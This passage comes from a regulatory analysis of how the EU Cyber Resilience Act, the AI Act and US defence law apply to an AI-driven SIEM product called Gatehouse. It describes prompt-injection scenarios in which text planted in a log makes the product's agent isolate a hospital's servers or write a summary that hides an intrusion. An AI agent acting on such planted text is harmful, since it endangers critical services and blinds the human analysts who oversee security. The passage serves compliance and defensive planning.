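The test results also go out of date when the maker changes the model or attackers get better models. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems, that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. A buyer therefore has reason to ask when the seller will next test Gatehouse, as well as how it did last time.

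### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of products with digital elements. It applies to manufacturers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and gives importers and distributors some duties too. Gatehouse is a product with digital elements because customers install it on their own machines. A service that runs entirely in the cloud might fall outside the Act and under other EU rules. The Act exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence, but Gatehouse doesn't qualify, because hospitals buy it too.

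The Act lists some kinds of product as "important" and divides them into two classes based on their core function. SIEM systems are in Class I. Firewalls and systems for detecting and preventing intrusions are in Class II, which has stricter assessment rules.

Gatehouse collects and analyses logs from many systems, so it looks like a Class I product. The agent makes this less certain. If the company redesigned Gatehouse to watch network traffic and stop intruders by itself, and sold it mainly for that purpose, an authority could reasonably place it in Class II. The company should record its reasons for choosing a class and make sure its advertising doesn't contradict them.

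The maker of a Class I product may assess the product itself if it fully applies the harmonised standards (standards the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) or an accepted alternative. Otherwise, an outside body has to take part. Class II products always need an outside assessment. EN 304 223 can help the company organise its evidence about the agent, but applying it doesn't qualify the company to assess its own product, because ETSI didn't write it as the Act's harmonised standard for SIEMs.

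### Known weaknesses and the attackers the Act has in mind

Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, resilience against denial of service, a small attack surface and limits on the damage an incident can do. The manufacturer must list the product's software components and exercise due care when it includes other people's code. It must also deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

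Products already on the market by that date are exempt from most of these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. If the company sold a plain SIEM before the deadline and later added an agent that could isolate machines, the addition would probably count as a substantial modification.

A manufacturer may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which is a difficult requirement for any product built on a language model. The company knows that attackers can sometimes deceive its model, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

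The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. If a program outside the model blocks the agent from isolating critical servers, an attacker who deceives the model still can't use it to isolate them. The company can therefore argue that the vulnerability is not exploitable for this purpose, even though the model can still be deceived.

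This argument is much weaker for a summary that hides an intrusion, because hiding it requires no forbidden action. The company would have to show that other parts of Gatehouse still alert an analyst to the intrusion, for instance through fixed detection rules that the agent can't override. It won't be clear how strictly the authorities will interpret the requirement until they begin to enforce it.

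The Act requires a level of security appropriate to the risks and leaves the manufacturer to assess them. A manufacturer that sells to power companies should therefore include state attackers in its assessment. However, one way it can show compliance is with a European security certificate at the "substantial" level, which is meant to resist attackers with limited skills and resources. Only the "high" level is meant for attackers with significant skills and resources. A power company that needs protection against a state should ask which level a certificate has, because both can satisfy the law.

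### Reporting an attack within a day

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. These duties cover older products too. Reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Suppose that at 09:00 on a Monday, the company obtains reliable evidence that an intruder used a log entry to make Gatehouse isolate a hospital's servers. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so the company would be unwise to treat this as a harmless quirk of language models. It would have to act as follows:

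1. Send an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday.
2. Send a fuller notification by 09:00 on Thursday, with general information about the product, the attack and any countermeasures.
3. Send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or a way to reduce the risk.

The third deadline doesn't depend on a complete fix for prompt injection. Removing the agent's permission to isolate servers would reduce the risk, so the 14 days could start when the company makes that change available. The company must also tell affected customers, who need to know quickly because the same log entry might work against them.

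The first two deadlines are the same for a severe incident, but the final report is due within a month of the second notification. These deadlines would apply if, for example, an attacker took over the company's publishing system and released a malicious update, as happened to LiteLLM. If the company finds a weakness in a component it obtained elsewhere, such as the model or a library, it must also tell the component's maintainer.

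A drawback of the rule is that a collection of reports about unfixed flaws would be valuable to a spy agency. Security specialists raised this objection while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, and the final text lets the national team delay sharing a report in some circumstances. Early warnings still help other customers and governments respond, but the reporting platform itself needs strong protection.

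Fines for breaking the main requirements or the reporting duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The smallest companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Whether Article 15 of the AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act seems to describe Gatehouse's problem exactly. It requires a high-risk AI system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make the model fail. Text planted in a log is a clear example of such an input.

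But Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The most likely way for Gatehouse to become one is through the part of Annex III that covers AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A power company's SIEM might seem to belong there. Hospitals aren't included in this part of the list.

Under Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. The recital's examples of safety components include water pressure monitoring systems and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

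If Gatehouse's maker intends it only for cybersecurity, it is therefore probably not high-risk by this route, and Article 15 doesn't bind it. Three things weaken that conclusion.

The recital guides interpretation but can't override the Act's articles, and the definition in Article 3 includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that wrongly isolates the computers controlling a power grid could cause such danger. The recital is clear enough for the company to reasonably rely on it, but a court would make the final decision.

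Because the recital includes the word "solely", the company could lose the recital's benefit if it advertised Gatehouse as a way to detect dangerous physical faults as well as intruders. A customer that changed the product's purpose in this way could take on the legal duties of a provider.

The product may also be high-risk if it monitors and evaluates the behaviour of workers, a use that Annex III covers separately. Many SIEMs look for employees who might steal data, and some give each person a risk score. If the company sells Gatehouse for that purpose, it can't rely on the recital on safety components and would need separate legal advice on the feature.

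The original Act applied these high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. A company with a high-risk feature should check the amended Act before relying on any of these dates.

If Gatehouse turned out to be high-risk, the company could meet the security part of the AI Act's Article 15 by meeting the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act allows this provided that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the necessary protection. The AI Act's other duties, such as human oversight and record-keeping, would still apply.

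The supplier of the underlying model has separate obligations. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on. These protections make theft or tampering less likely, but they don't show that Gatehouse can safely read a log containing text written by an attacker.

Oddly, an AI system that can disconnect the computers controlling water pumps probably isn't high-risk, although one that monitors water pressure can be. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of this gap, but its main requirements don't apply for another year. Until then, a power company's best protection is its contract, which could require the tests and approval gates that aren't yet mandatory.

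### Selling to the US military

If the US customer is a civilian agency, it has to secure its own systems with NIST's controls. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, adds requirements specific to AI if the customer belongs to the Defense Department.

Section 1512 required the department to adopt a policy on the security of its AI within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks and supply-chain attacks. An attacker might compromise Gatehouse by similar routes.

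Section 1513 calls for a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for AI that the department buys, covering risks from staff, suppliers, tampering and theft. The framework should build on existing rules for defence contractors, and the strictest requirements should apply to the systems of greatest interest to capable attackers. Congress thus comes closer than the EU to designing its rules with state attackers in mind, and an agent that can isolate military computers would be an obvious target for them.

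The section applies to the department, which has to pass the requirements on through procurement rules or individual contracts. Gatehouse's maker should therefore check its own contract, because the statute doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. If the department relies mainly on documents, the company could satisfy the department without Gatehouse being tested against an adaptive attack.

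The same act also bans DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems. A company that runs Gatehouse on a Chinese open-weight model to keep European customers' evidence in-house may therefore need a different model for the American military. If so, it would have to repeat its injection tests.

The table summarises how each rule applies to Gatehouse in December 2026.

| Rule | Force | Attacker assumed | Evidence demanded |
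|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary draft; a contract can make it binding | Attackers who use AI or manipulate it, with no set grade | No fixed test or pass mark |
| NIST's overlays for AI | In development; meant to guide the choice of controls | Depends on the agency's risk assessment | Assessment of the controls the agency chooses |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary; a contract can make it binding | Whoever is in the organisation's threat model | Documents and security tests, preferably by independent testers |
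| MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list | Voluntary | Anyone using the listed techniques | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Binds the manufacturer since 11 September 2026 | Anyone actively exploiting the product | Reports, starting within 24 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act: product security | Binds the manufacturer from 11 December 2027 | Depends on the risk assessment; a "substantial" certificate assumes limited skills and resources | Risk assessment, technical documents and tests, with an outside assessment in some cases |
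| AI Act, Article 15 | Probably doesn't apply if the product is solely for cybersecurity | Unauthorised third parties who exploit the system's weaknesses | For high-risk systems, technical documents and a conformity assessment |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Binds the Defense Department; reaches sellers through procurement rules and contracts | Includes highly capable attackers for the most sensitive systems | Depends on the department's framework and the contract |
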